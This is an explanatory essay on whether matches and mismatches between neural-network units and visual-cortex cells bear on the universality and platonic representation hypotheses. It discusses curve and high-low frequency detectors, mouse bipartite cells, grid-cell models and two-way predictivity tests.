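# What matches and mismatches between network units and brain cells imply for the universality of learned features

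## Units, features and the two convergence hypotheses

Artificial neural networks and the visual cortex can both recognize things, such as a dog, from patterns of light. A network does this by passing numbers through a stack of layers, each made of many small computing elements. Each element takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, in many designs replaces a negative result with zero, and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. For about fifteen years, researchers have compared the insides of such networks with recordings from brains. They have found that some elements respond to the same things as cells in the visual cortex, while others seem to have no counterpart there.

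Two broader hypotheses depend on how one interprets that picture. The universality hypothesis is that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. The platonic representation hypothesis is that models' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the models grow more capable. Both are easy to overstate because words like "neuron", "feature" and "match" each have several meanings.

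### What a unit responds to

A *unit* is one of those computing elements. A layer with 500 units turns each picture into 500 numbers, so the layer's activity for that picture is a point in a 500-dimensional space, and each unit is one coordinate. Many papers use "neuron" to mean a unit, so "cell" is the safer word for a biological neuron.

The weights are unlabelled, so finding out what a unit responds to takes experiments. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) ran several on unit 3b:379 in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They used an optimisation procedure to alter images so that the unit fired as strongly as possible, and got curves every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for variety. They also looked at which photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, excited the unit most. These contained curves in one particular orientation, but many showed clocks,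 so the photographs alone might have suggested a clock detector. To test curves without clocks, they drew plain arcs of varying orientation and radius. Some of these drove the unit 24 standard deviations above its average activity on photographs.

They also plotted tuning curves, which show how strongly a unit responds as one property of the stimulus changes. When orientation is varied, the activity of 3b:379 peaks at one angle and fades on either side, where the next unit in the same family responds instead.

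The label "curve detector" fits the unit's strong responses better than its weak ones. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand. When he and his colleagues weighted each response by its size, curves, including imperfect ones, accounted for 55% of the unit's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible, since some images he had labelled as unrelated contained faint curves. But it leaves some doubt about what the unit detects, which matters for any claim that a unit and a cell detect "the same thing".

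Several of these methods come from visual neuroscience, as Olah, Cammarata and colleagues note in *Zoom In* (2020), the essay that set out the programme of studying networks piece by piece. To study a cell in V1, the primary visual cortex, an experimenter places an electrode beside it, shows bars at different angles, counts the spikes and plots a tuning curve whose peak is the cell's preferred orientation. Bars are less useful in IT, the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision in primates, because it is much harder to predict what cells there respond to. Experimenters can optimise images for these cells, as they can for network units. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from macaques in V1, in the intermediate area V4 and in the posterior part of IT. A generative network made the images, the monkey saw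 each one for a tenth of a second, and a search algorithm used the firing rates to choose the next batch. At one IT site, the search arrived at a brown curved surface with one generator and something like a bird on grass with another. The two pictures drove the site about equally, and they shared a curved edge, which in the second picture was the bird's neck.

### Features and superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that a system represents, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own unit, and 3b:379 comes close to that. But InceptionV1 also contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property common to all three. Wang and Ponce point out that a cell in the visual cortex may similarly respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge,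 though they suspect that small shared motifs, such as a curved edge, often explain such combinations.

The leading explanation for the network unit is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over several units. Olah and colleagues traced an example in InceptionV1, where one layer has a unit for cars that combines wheels at the bottom with windows at the top. The next layer has no pure car unit and instead spreads the car feature over a number of units that mainly detect dogs. This causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

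A feature can therefore sit in one unit or lie along a *direction*, meaning a weighted combination of units (0.6 of this one, 0.2 of that one, minus 0.4 of a third). As a result, counting units and counting features can give opposite impressions. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports two such results. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 language models that started from different random weights and found that only 1–5% of units recurred. Later studies found features to be highly similar across models by using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. An SAE can find a direction regardless of which units it combines.

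The term "feature" is widely used, but its definition is not fully settled. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. "Any function of the input" is too loose because it includes mixtures such as cat-plus-car. "Any property that humans understand" is too narrow because it would exclude a chemical regularity that AlphaFold, the protein-structure system, might pick up but no chemist had noticed. They leaned towards defining features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a unit, and acknowledged that this is slightly circular. This definition also assumes a good deal of universality, which is awkward when universality is the hypothesis being tested.

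Defining features by human understanding creates a similar problem for *coverage*, the share of a model's internal features that humans can describe with concepts they have or can learn. If only describable properties counted as features, coverage would be 100% by definition.

### The universality hypothesis

*Zoom In* makes three claims that it labels speculative, and the last is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them, for instance the weights through which earlier line and curve detectors feed 3b:379. The claim is about artificial networks, and Olah and colleagues called their evidence for it anecdotal. They mentioned brains separately, as an extension one would be tempted to speculate about if the hypothesis held for networks. If universality were true in the strongest sense, they wrote,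 researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and use it across models. If it were mostly false, researchers would have to study a handful of important models one at a time.

The labels "strong" and "weak" come from *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023). In the strong form, all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits. In the weak form, the models' solutions share common principles, but each model implements them with features and circuits that are somewhat arbitrary.

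Chughtai and colleagues trained small networks on group composition, which includes tasks such as addition on a clock face with 113 hours. A network can do this addition by turning each number into a rotation, combining the two rotations and reading the sum off the result. One hour can correspond to one step around the circle, or two, or seventeen. Across groups and architectures, the networks consistently learned a general version of this method. Networks trained from different random seeds differed in which rotations (or, for other groups, which matrices) they used, how many they used, and the order in which they learned them. Chughtai and colleagues took these results as evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

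Not everyone distinguishes even these two hypotheses. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that "universality" may refer to shared features, to shared roles of units or circuits, or to shared algorithms, and that researchers rarely specify which. Which meaning is intended matters for comparisons with the brain, because a unit with no counterpart in cortex is a counterexample to strong universality, if that hypothesis applies to brains at all. Weak universality is compatible with such a unit, so it is also hard to test by looking at units one by one.

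### The platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that scale drives this convergence. They argue that a photograph and its caption both result from the same events in the world, so a system that models either well enough has to learn the statistics of those events. Vision models and language models should therefore end up with similar representations. Another reason they give is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reopens the question of whether convergence increases with scale.

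"Alike" has an exact meaning here. A representation is a function *f* that assigns a list of numbers to each input, and Huh and colleagues characterise it by its kernel,

K(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩,

the inner product of the responses to two inputs, which measures how similar those responses are. To compare two models they take each input, list its nearest neighbours in both, and count how many appear on both lists. If a photograph of a beagle has ten nearest neighbours in each model and three of them coincide, the score for that photograph is 0.3. Between language and vision models the average reached 0.16, out of a possible 1, and they leave open whether that is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with most of the differences still to explain.

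The hypothesis concerns *representational geometry*, the pattern of distances between a system's responses to different inputs, and this procedure does not refer to individual units. Its application to brains is limited because the argument covers only systems that perform well on many tasks, and two systems with access to different information cannot fully converge. Huh and colleagues discuss brains only in a short section. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) drew out the implication that if models converge on a representation of the world, and the brain has one too, then models and brains should converge on each other.

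### Four things a counterpart can be

Two networks can represent features with the same geometry even when their individual units respond differently. Suppose network A has two units. The first outputs 1 when an image contains a curve and 0 otherwise, and the second does the same for fur. Network B represents the same two features rotated by 45 degrees, so its first unit computes 0.71 × (curve − fur) and its second computes 0.71 × (curve + fur).

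| Image | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curve only | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Fur only | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Curve and fur | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Network A has a curve detector, but network B does not. B's first unit becomes more active for curves and less active for fur, and its second becomes more active for both. Across the four images, every unit in B has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with every unit in A, whereas a matching unit would have a correlation of 1. The correlations get weaker when a feature is spread over more units. A feature spread evenly over 1,000 independent units of equal variance correlates with each of them at only about 0.03.

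The distances, meanwhile, have not moved. From "curve only" to "fur only" is √(1² + 1²) = 1.41 in A and √(1.41² + 0²) = 1.41 in B. From "curve only" to "curve and fur" is 1 in A and √(0.71² + 0.71²) = 1 in B. The other four pairs agree as well, and so do the inner products, which means that the two networks have the same kernel and any score computed from the kernel rates them as identical. (Cells cannot fire at negative rates, but adding a constant to a unit's responses changes no distance.)

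A system's *native axes* are the coordinate axes defined by its units or cells. The curve feature lies along a native axis in A but diagonally between two in B. If A is a network and B is a patch of cortex, whether A's curve unit has a biological counterpart depends on which of four meanings of "counterpart" we use.

The narrowest kind of match is between one unit and one cell that respond to the same property and whose tuning curves peak in the same place. The curve unit has no counterpart among brain cells by this standard.

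One can also ask about whole populations, and whether the native axes of two systems match on average. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, pair each unit or brain measurement in one system with the most correlated unit in the other, then rotate the second system's axes at random and see whether the correlation on fresh inputs drops. If it does, the native axes are *privileged*: they fit the other system better than randomly rotated axes do. That can be true when no single pair looks impressive, and a few striking pairs do not guarantee it. In the example the answer is again no, since B sits at the worst possible angle to A and almost any further rotation would improve the fit. (Elhage and colleagues use "privileged basis" for something else, a layer whose architecture gives features a reason to line up with units,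 whether or not they do.)

A looser standard is that a direction across units matches a direction across cells. The example does meet this standard, because adding the responses of B's two cells and multiplying by 0.71 gives 1 for both images with a curve and 0 for the others. Much of the evidence on brains uses this looser standard. Of the 25 brain-imaging studies that López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed, 22 fit a linear map from a model's activity to the brain's responses and measure how well it predicts them. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, call agreement up to such a map (plus a constant shift) weak alignment. They call agreement axis by axis, apart from order and scale, strong alignment.

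Finally, the geometry may match without anyone having identified a shared feature. If every distance agrees exactly, as in the example, some rotation or reflection maps one system onto the other, so each direction in one corresponds to a direction in the other. But real scores are far from exact, and two systems can agree on coarse groupings, such as animals and vehicles, while differing in most of the finer features. A good linear fit also doesn't guarantee similar distances, because a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others.

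Methods that discard the axes have become common in neuroscience. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) ask whether the single-cell tuning these methods disregard is arbitrary. The same doubt applies to the platonic hypothesis, because it could be true of a network and a brain that have no matching units.

### From units to concepts

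Inferring from biological counterparts how well humans can understand a network requires answering two questions. The first is whether matches or mismatches between network units and brain cells show if different learning systems learn the same features. The second is whether human concepts will describe most of what goes on inside an advanced model if networks and brains do learn the same features, and whether much of it will stay beyond description if they don't.

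Either step can fail while the other holds. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, allow that different systems may converge on similar abstractions that do not match human-interpretable concepts. Conversely, people can learn to describe a feature they did not expect. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by units that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. They later found these units simple and useful for detecting the edge of an object against a blurred background. They worked this out by studying the network, without brain recordings.

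There are three positions in the debate over the first step. One is that matches between units and cells show convergence, because the world and the task leave a good learner little choice of features. Another is that units and cells without partners show divergence, despite the well-known matches. A third is that the unit is the wrong thing to compare, so counting matches and mismatches settles little until researchers have examined directions and geometry.

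## The view that matching units show features are fixed by the world

Evolution shaped the visual cortex by selecting among animals that had to find food and avoid predators. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure for networks, shaped InceptionV1 by adjusting it to sort photographs into categories. The two processes have very little in common, but both involve the visual world and the need to make sense of it. People who take unit matches as evidence for universality argue that these shared factors are the likeliest reason a brain cell and a network unit would respond to the same property of an image.

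How far a match supports that conclusion depends on how likely the match would have been anyway. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after the match = odds before × P(match | the world fixes the feature) / P(match | it does not).

The argument from independent origins amounts to the claim that a match would be unlikely if the world did not fix features. But the chance of a match by luck grows with the number of comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network has 200 kinds of unit and that a newly found kind of cell has a 1% chance of resembling any given one by luck. The chance that it resembles at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If someone named the unit in advance, the chance is 1%. This is why Olah and colleagues put so much weight on prediction. They wrote in 2020 that if networks could predict features that biologists later found, this would be "extremely strong evidence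 for the universality hypothesis".

### Edges and curves

The oldest match involves edges. Vision networks trained on natural images reliably learn Gabor filters in their first layer. These are small patches of stripes that fade towards the rim, and each responds to an edge or bar at one angle. Many cells in V1 respond similarly. A theoretical result helps explain why. A code that describes natural images with few active elements resembles the Gabor code of V1, a finding that *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) lists among the famous results of theoretical neuroscience. The derivation needs neither evolution nor a classification task, so it is good evidence that the statistics of images explain much of why these filters appear.

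Gabor filters, which detect edges, can arise in so many ways that finding them in both a network and a brain is only weak evidence about whether more specialised features recur too.

Curve detectors are stronger evidence. Olah and colleagues found them in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with different architectures, and biologists had already reported curve-selective cells in animals. But this match was easy to predict. A curve is a chain of edges at slowly changing angles, so curve detectors are obviously useful to a system that already detects edges. Researchers who knew about the cells also knew what to look for in the networks. A unit that nobody expected, in a network whose designers had no such cell to copy, would be more informative.

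### The high-low frequency detectors

Schubert and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, described what looked like such a case. In mixed3a, an early layer of InceptionV1, they found fifteen of the units that had at first confused Olah and colleagues. These units respond to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side and coarse detail (low spatial frequency) on the other. Schubert and colleagues said they would not have expected such units beforehand. They noted that biologists had already found curve detectors in animal cortex, but they cited no comparable cell for the new units. The closest parallels they gave from outside neural networks were photographers' taste for blurred backgrounds and the use of blur as a depth cue in virtual reality.

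They tested the description with much the same methods that had worked on curve detectors. Only the contrast between fine and coarse detail stayed the same across a unit's optimised images. The photographs that most excited a unit often showed a textured object in focus against a blurred background, such as the lattice of a microphone or the small feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the same unit also fired for the text of a watermark and for brushed metal beside a shiny screen on a music player, so it detects a change in fineness whether or not an object ends there. They also drew patterns with a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other, and rotated them. Each of the fifteen units responded most strongly to a limited range of angles, and together they covered the full circle.

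They could also see from the weights how the network builds these units. The weights into all fifteen fall into the same two groups, one from units that respond to fine texture and the other from units that respond to coarse texture. The angle of the texture has little effect on either set of units. In a high-low detector, for example, fine texture might excite the detector when it is on the left and inhibit it when it is on the right, while coarse texture does the opposite. The two sets of weights are nearly mirror images. Arranging the same two inputs differently in space gives a detector for a different angle.

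The high-low detectors feed mainly into boundary detectors in the next layer. Schubert and colleagues ranked the units in that layer by the strength of their connections from the high-low detectors, and eight of the top twenty help detect some sort of boundary. Many of these respond in roughly the same way whichever side has the fine detail, which makes sense for a unit that detects where one thing stops and another starts.

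Units of the same kind appear in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. A version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places had three candidates. In the other networks where Schubert and colleagues decomposed the incoming weights, they found the same fine and coarse components. This is one of the better-documented cases of universality in the original sense, covering a circuit as well as a feature. Schubert and colleagues acknowledged that a synthetic training set might not produce such units at all.

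Some neuroscientists had meanwhile told Olah and colleagues that high-low frequency detectors might be a feature to look for in biology.

### Bipartite cells in the mouse

A candidate counterpart came from a study with a broader aim. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied which changes to an image leave a V1 cell's response intact. Earlier studies had mostly used gratings, objects or faces, because nobody can show an animal every possible image. Ding and colleagues got around this limit with a closed-loop experiment that ran over two days.

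On the first day, awake mice saw 5,100 photographs from ImageNet for half a second each, while a microscope recorded calcium signals, which rise when a cell fires, from thousands of cells in an upper layer of V1. Overnight, the team trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image. These models, often called digital twins, serve here as tools for studying the cells. Unlike InceptionV1, they were trained on the recordings. On photographs held back from training, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses, corrected for noise in the recordings, was 0.71 across 33,714 cells from 14 mice.

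Ding and colleagues then used the twin to run a search too long for the animal to sit through. For each cell, they looked for the image that would excite it most, then for twenty more that differed from each other as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while keeping the predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum. The cell needs the features that all twenty images share and tolerates changes in the others.

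On the second day they showed the mice the images and recorded from the same cells. Across 500 cells in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, reasonably close to the predicted 85%. Control images, altered in random directions, were closer to the best image in pixels than the varied images were, but produced only 55% of the response that the varied images did. Resemblance to the best image therefore does not fully explain the response to the varied images.

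For many cells, the twenty images had a common layout. In one part of the receptive field, the region of the scene to which a cell responds, the same pattern appeared in the same place each time. In the rest, different crops of a single texture worked about equally well. Ding and colleagues called these cells bipartite. To check this description, they built new images with this layout and showed them to the mice. The new images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images. Images built on the simpler assumption that the cell tolerates shifts everywhere produced only 31%.

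In about three quarters of 1,200 randomly chosen cells, the shift-tolerant part also preferred a higher spatial frequency than the fixed part, a bias that barely appeared in simulated versions of the textbook V1 cells. Ding and colleagues then took photographs of birds, kept the outlines, and filled bird and background with different gratings. They tested these images on the twin, not on the mice. The twin predicted that 99.1% of the cells would respond best to a crop containing an outline: 39.2% to one where only the spatial frequency changed, 21.6% to one where only the angle changed, and 38.3% to one where both did.

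In *How mice see* (2026), the Bernstein Network's press release about the work, Andreas Tolias of Stanford says that one needs such signals to separate an object from its background. Schubert and colleagues had given much the same account of the units in InceptionV1.

### How close the match is

| | High-low frequency units | Bipartite cells |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | Fine detail on one side, coarse on the other | Two parts, usually with finer detail in one |
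| Fine part | Responds to fine detail in general | Responds to any crop of one preferred texture |
| Coarse part | Responds to coarse detail in general | Needs a particular pattern in a particular place |
| Wiring | Fine and coarse ingredients with opposite signs | Not yet traced |
| Where found | About a third of the way through the network | V1, the first stage of visual cortex |
| Likely use | Evidence for object boundaries | Evidence for object boundaries |

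The resemblance extends slightly beyond the layout. The units fire at changes between fine and coarse detail even where there is no object boundary, and the cells' preferences were similar. With the bird outlines, the two parts of a cell's receptive field lined up with the fine and coarse regions, regardless of which region was the bird.

The network units and the brain cells differ in the coarse part. When Ding and colleagues replaced its contents with random pieces of natural images, the cells' responses fell to 55%. A unit that needed only something coarse there should have responded well to many of those pieces. The fine part of a cell is selective too, since swapping in a texture that suited another cell lowered the response to 74%.

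Spatial frequency by itself also has only a minor influence on a typical cell. Ding and colleagues used the twin to measure how the predicted response varied with the fineness of natural patches. The median correlation was −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the shift-tolerant part. Both signs are right for a high-low detector, but the correlations account for only about 2% and 1% of the variation. A bias found in three quarters of cells also differs in kind from a family of fifteen specialised units. It is unclear whether the cells form a family that covers every angle, because Ding and colleagues sorted them by how much variation they tolerate.

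Olah and colleagues had warned about this kind of case, pointing out that a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will have highly correlated responses but still be importantly different features. The direct test would be to show mice the rotating two-frequency patterns from the InceptionV1 study, or to show InceptionV1 the images made for the mice, and compare the tuning curves. Neither team reports doing this. Until someone does, the bipartite cells are best described as loose counterparts of the units. They share a layout and probably a function, but nobody has paired a unit with a cell whose tuning peaks in the same place.

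The circuits are even further from matching. Ding and colleagues examined wiring using a dataset that combines recordings from mouse cortex with an electron-microscope map of its connections. They found that cells tend to be more tolerant than their input cells. But this analysis included only 19 input cells, and it does not show how a bipartite cell gets its two parts.

The team's wording has become more careful. In the April 2025 version of the preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, the abstract ended with a mention of the artificial units and the suggestion "that universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". The abstract in *Nature Neuroscience* drops that sentence, and the press release doesn't mention the artificial units either. The published discussion keeps the comparison, but a "striking resemblance" has become a property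 that "closely parallels" the high-low detectors, and the frequency bias "may be a common feature" of both kinds of system. The team also notes there that other species, including primates, remain to be compared. Abstracts lose sentences for many reasons, so the cut is not evidence of a retraction, but the claim about universal representations comes from the preprint and not the published paper.

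The match was partly a prediction, because the units came first and people had already named them as a candidate. But Ding and colleagues did not set out to test that candidate. They surveyed cells without a particular pattern in mind, which protects against seeing what one hopes to see, and compared the result with known units afterwards. They also likened another group of cells, which tolerate shifts across the whole receptive field, to texture units in networks. Using the invented numbers above, the chance of a lucky resemblance is somewhere between 1% and 87%, and the fact that the candidate was named in advance moves it towards the lower end.

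### Grid cells, where modellers had built in the match

Grid cells are an example of how badly the argument can go wrong. They are involved in navigation rather than vision, and they sit in the entorhinal cortex, which sends input to the hippocampus. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell fires when the rat reaches any point of an imaginary triangular lattice covering the floor. Several lines of evidence link these cells to path integration, in which an animal tracks its position by adding up its own movements.

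From 2018, several groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, also found grid-like behaviour in networks that navigate by vision and even in networks with non-spatial tasks. They took this as support for the view that grid coding is effective in both brains and machines. According to the abstract, however, the navigation result needed "a proper setting of training parameters".

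Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested other settings in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*. They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated animal's position in a square arena 2.2 metres wide, given its starting point and velocity. Most succeeded, with errors under 10 centimetres. Few developed grid units, even though the researchers concentrated the search around settings that had already produced grids for others, and counted a network as possibly having grid units if just one unit scored above their threshold.

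What made the difference was the form in which the network had to report position. Ordinary coordinates gave no grids. Nor did a bank of outputs that each peak at one spot in the arena and fade smoothly with distance. Grids appeared when each output had a dip around its peak, as in

P(d) = α_E exp(−d²/2σ_E²) − α_I exp(−d²/2σ_I²),

where d is the distance from the output's preferred spot and σ_I is larger than σ_E. Even then they appeared only for a narrow range of amplitudes α_E and α_I.

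Any pattern over the floor is a sum of waves. A smooth bump consists mostly of very long waves, so it does not favour a repeating pattern. Subtracting a wider bump removes much of the longest waves and leaves a band around one intermediate wavelength. A network that has to produce such outputs does better if its units' activity repeats at that wavelength, and if that activity cannot go below zero, a hexagonal arrangement works better than a square one. Choosing this form of output therefore largely determines that a grid will appear, and the grid's spacing followed the chosen σ_E.

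The outputs stand in for place cells, hippocampal cells that fire at particular locations, but real place cells have no such dip. The areas where real place cells fire also vary in size, and many cells have several. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the outputs that variety, the networks tracked position just as well, but the grids disappeared. They concluded that nobody would have predicted grid cells from these networks without already knowing about them.

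The modellers they had criticised replied, and further rebuttals followed. Dorrell and Whittington, reviewing the dispute, do not think the need for fine-tuning defeats the modellers' case, since the brain could use the settings that work. That seems right. Evolution tunes its settings too, so the share of a programmer's settings that produce a unit is not the probability that evolution would produce it. Dorrell and Whittington consider the unrealistic outputs a much more serious problem.

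They also describe later models that produce grid cells without those outputs, including one from Schaeffer and others. In their account, grid cells arise because the code must support path integration and distinguish positions accurately, using limited activity that never goes below zero. Dorrell and Whittington built one of the models they discuss, so they are not neutral, though they thank researchers from both sides for reading drafts.

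If they are right, the match is evidence again, but for the narrower claim that the task and particular hardware constraints together fix the unit. Units can also match when the mechanisms differ. In some standard networks, a separate population of units with striped firing patterns does the path integration, and the network can work without its grid units, whereas in the leading account of the rat's circuit the grid cells are essential.

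The main objection does not apply to the high-low frequency detectors. Nobody could have tuned InceptionV1 to reproduce bipartite cells, because nobody had described them. The network was trained to predict category labels, which do not specify fine or coarse texture. Ruling out such tuning is the case's greatest strength, and it is why the order of discovery matters so much. But Schubert and colleagues looked at only a handful of architectures and two large sets of photographs, nothing like the 11,000 networks, so it is still unclear how much one could change the images or the task before the units disappeared.

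Schaeffer and colleagues also give a general reason to find single-unit matches surprising. Many objectives can share a solution, and one objective can have many solutions because the same information can be spread over a large number of units in many ways. They expect unit-by-unit agreement only where the demands of the task outweigh everything peculiar to the system. Theorists have since tried to say when that happens, and experimenters have tested it by rotating axes. On this view, a genuine match is very informative, but matches should not be common.

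### How independent the samples are

A network and an animal are less independent as sources of evidence than the argument assumes, because both process images with the same statistics: surfaces with uniform texture, borders where the texture changes, and edges at every angle. This is no objection to the claim that the world fixes features, since shared statistics are the proposed cause, but it limits the conclusion to something like "systems that process natural images under pressure to recognise things tend to find this feature". The evidence doesn't support the same claim about systems that learn from other data, and Schubert and colleagues concede this in their remark about synthetic images.

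Other shared causes pose more of a problem for this view. Human photographers took the pictures in ImageNet, and they tend to focus on an object and let the background blur. Human vision and camera lenses therefore helped shape the training data, including the contrast between sharp and blurred areas to which the high-low units often respond. Ding and colleagues also used ImageNet, both to train the digital twin and to find out what the cells prefer. This cannot explain why the cells exist, since the mice were between six and seventeen weeks old and had not grown up looking at ImageNet. But it may have affected which properties of the cells the study found. The playback experiments guard against false positives, since the cells did respond to the images, but they can't reveal a preference that the twin did not predict.

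The networks' architecture isn't independent of biology either. Ding and colleagues note that convolutional networks were inspired by the idea of a visual hierarchy that combines simple detectors into more complex ones. Each unit in an early layer sees a small patch of the image, as a V1 cell does, and in many designs its output, like a cell's firing rate, can't fall below zero. Dorrell and Whittington observe that successful models of grid cells all rely on some form of this last constraint. Part of what looks like convergence may therefore come from design choices that engineers took from biology. Similarly, finding the same unit in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 is weaker evidence than three independent discoveries would be, since all three are convolutional networks that learned from similar photographs.

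The mouse result is still interesting because a rodent's V1 and a photo classifier both seem to register where fine texture meets coarse, and researchers noticed this in the classifier first. That makes it more likely that natural images lead learners to certain early features. It is much weaker evidence about later features, because edges, curves and high-low contrasts all belong to the early stages of vision, where the input has the most influence. Olah and colleagues left open whether the recurrence of such low-level features is the exception or the rule. Fifteen units in mixed3a have a plausible counterpart in the mouse, but how much that matters depends partly on how many other units in that layer have none.

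## The view that units without counterparts show networks see differently

People who think networks represent images differently from brains argue that networks contain many features without counterparts in the brain, and that the usual way of scoring networks against brains hides them. Researchers can find cortical features in a network by searching for matches, but they can't learn from that search how much else the network contains.

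Researchers usually fit a linear map from a network's units to the recorded cells and test its predictions on new pictures. Suppose cortex represents 100 independent features, each in its own cell, and a network has one unit for each of these and 400 more for other features. The fit gives the 400 extra units a weight of zero and predicts every cell perfectly. If researchers predict the units from the cells instead, they succeed for 100 units and fail for 400, so the average score is 20%.

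### Predicting units from cells

In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) ran the test in both directions with recordings from macaque IT. According to York University's press release, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), they used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, chairs and faces, against various backgrounds. Another 300 pictures showed the same objects in stylised forms, such as outlines and drawings.

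Networks that explained about half of the variance in the cells' responses often contained units whose responses could not be predicted from the cells. When Muzellec and Kar predicted one monkey's cells from another's, the scores were similar in both directions. They concluded that the asymmetry between networks and monkeys reflects a real mismatch, and that the units that could not be predicted represent dimensions the brain cannot access.

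In *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) call the network units that brain cells predict well "common" and those they predict poorly "unique". Across object categories, the best-predicted units were better than the worst-predicted ones at predicting how well people and macaques tell objects apart. How much of a network the cells can predict depends on the number of dimensions in its features, its training objective, and how well it resists adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to fool it.

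Kar suggests that networks solve visual tasks partly with strategies the brain may not use. The link with behaviour is consistent with this, but also with the possibility that the units without counterparts in the brain contribute little to the network's own decisions. Removing those units and measuring the network's accuracy would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Changing the asymmetry in training

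A follow-up from August 2026 tested whether the asymmetry is a fixed property of networks. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, changed how a layer's activity spreads over its dimensions. One can rank the directions in which a layer's responses vary, from the most variable to the least. The share of variance along the *i*-th direction falls off roughly as

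λᵢ ∝ i^(−α).

The tenth direction has 10% of the variance of the first when α = 1 and about 3% when α = 1.5, so a larger α concentrates the activity in fewer directions.

Kostousov and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by giving two altered versions of the same photograph similar representations. They added a penalty proportional to the gap between the layer's α and a target value. They used no brain data in training, and afterwards compared the layer with responses from 168 sites in macaque IT to 3,200 images.

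In the ordinary network, the IT sites explained 12% of the variance in the units. In the networks with the largest α they explained 29%. A combined score that penalises asymmetry rose from about 20% to 31%. This score is the harmonic mean of the two directions,

B = 2FR / (F + R),

where F is how well units predict cells and R is how well cells predict units. Solving for F gives roughly 60% before and 33% after. Rounding makes the first figure uncertain, but it can hardly be below 45%. Kostousov and colleagues describe the loss in F as modest, which seems generous. An ordinary average of the two directions would have stayed about level or fallen.

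So training can change the asymmetry, but it is less clear that it made the network more like a brain. A layer that varies in fewer directions is easier to predict from 168 sites, even if those directions are no closer to cortical ones. The score also kept improving beyond α = 1, the value that earlier work reported for visual cortex, so copying the cortical spectrum does not explain the gain. Units across the layer became easier to predict, but the worst-predicted fifth gained much less than the best-predicted fifth, in which the cells came to explain 45% of the variance. Kostousov and colleagues tested one architecture at one layer against one set of recordings, and they acknowledge that the penalty may have changed other properties of the network.

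### Images that only the network treats as equivalent

Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look the same colour. Such pairs, called metamers, show which differences the eye discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started with noise and adjusted it until it produced the same activity at a chosen layer as a natural image or sound. Later layers then responded in nearly the same way to the adjusted noise and the original. They tested whether people could recognise the resulting images and sounds.

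When the matched layer was late in the network, people often could not recognise the metamers at all. This happened in both vision and hearing, whether or not the networks were trained on labels. Changes to training made the metamers more recognisable to people but did not remove the gap between people and networks.

This evidence doesn't depend on a small sample of cells, because people judged the images with their whole visual system. It also shows a different kind of divergence. The units that no cell predicts in Muzellec and Kar's study suggest that the network has something extra, whereas a metamer shows that the network has discarded a difference that people use. Ordinary prediction tests can miss this loss because the discarded cues and the retained ones tend to occur together in natural photographs.

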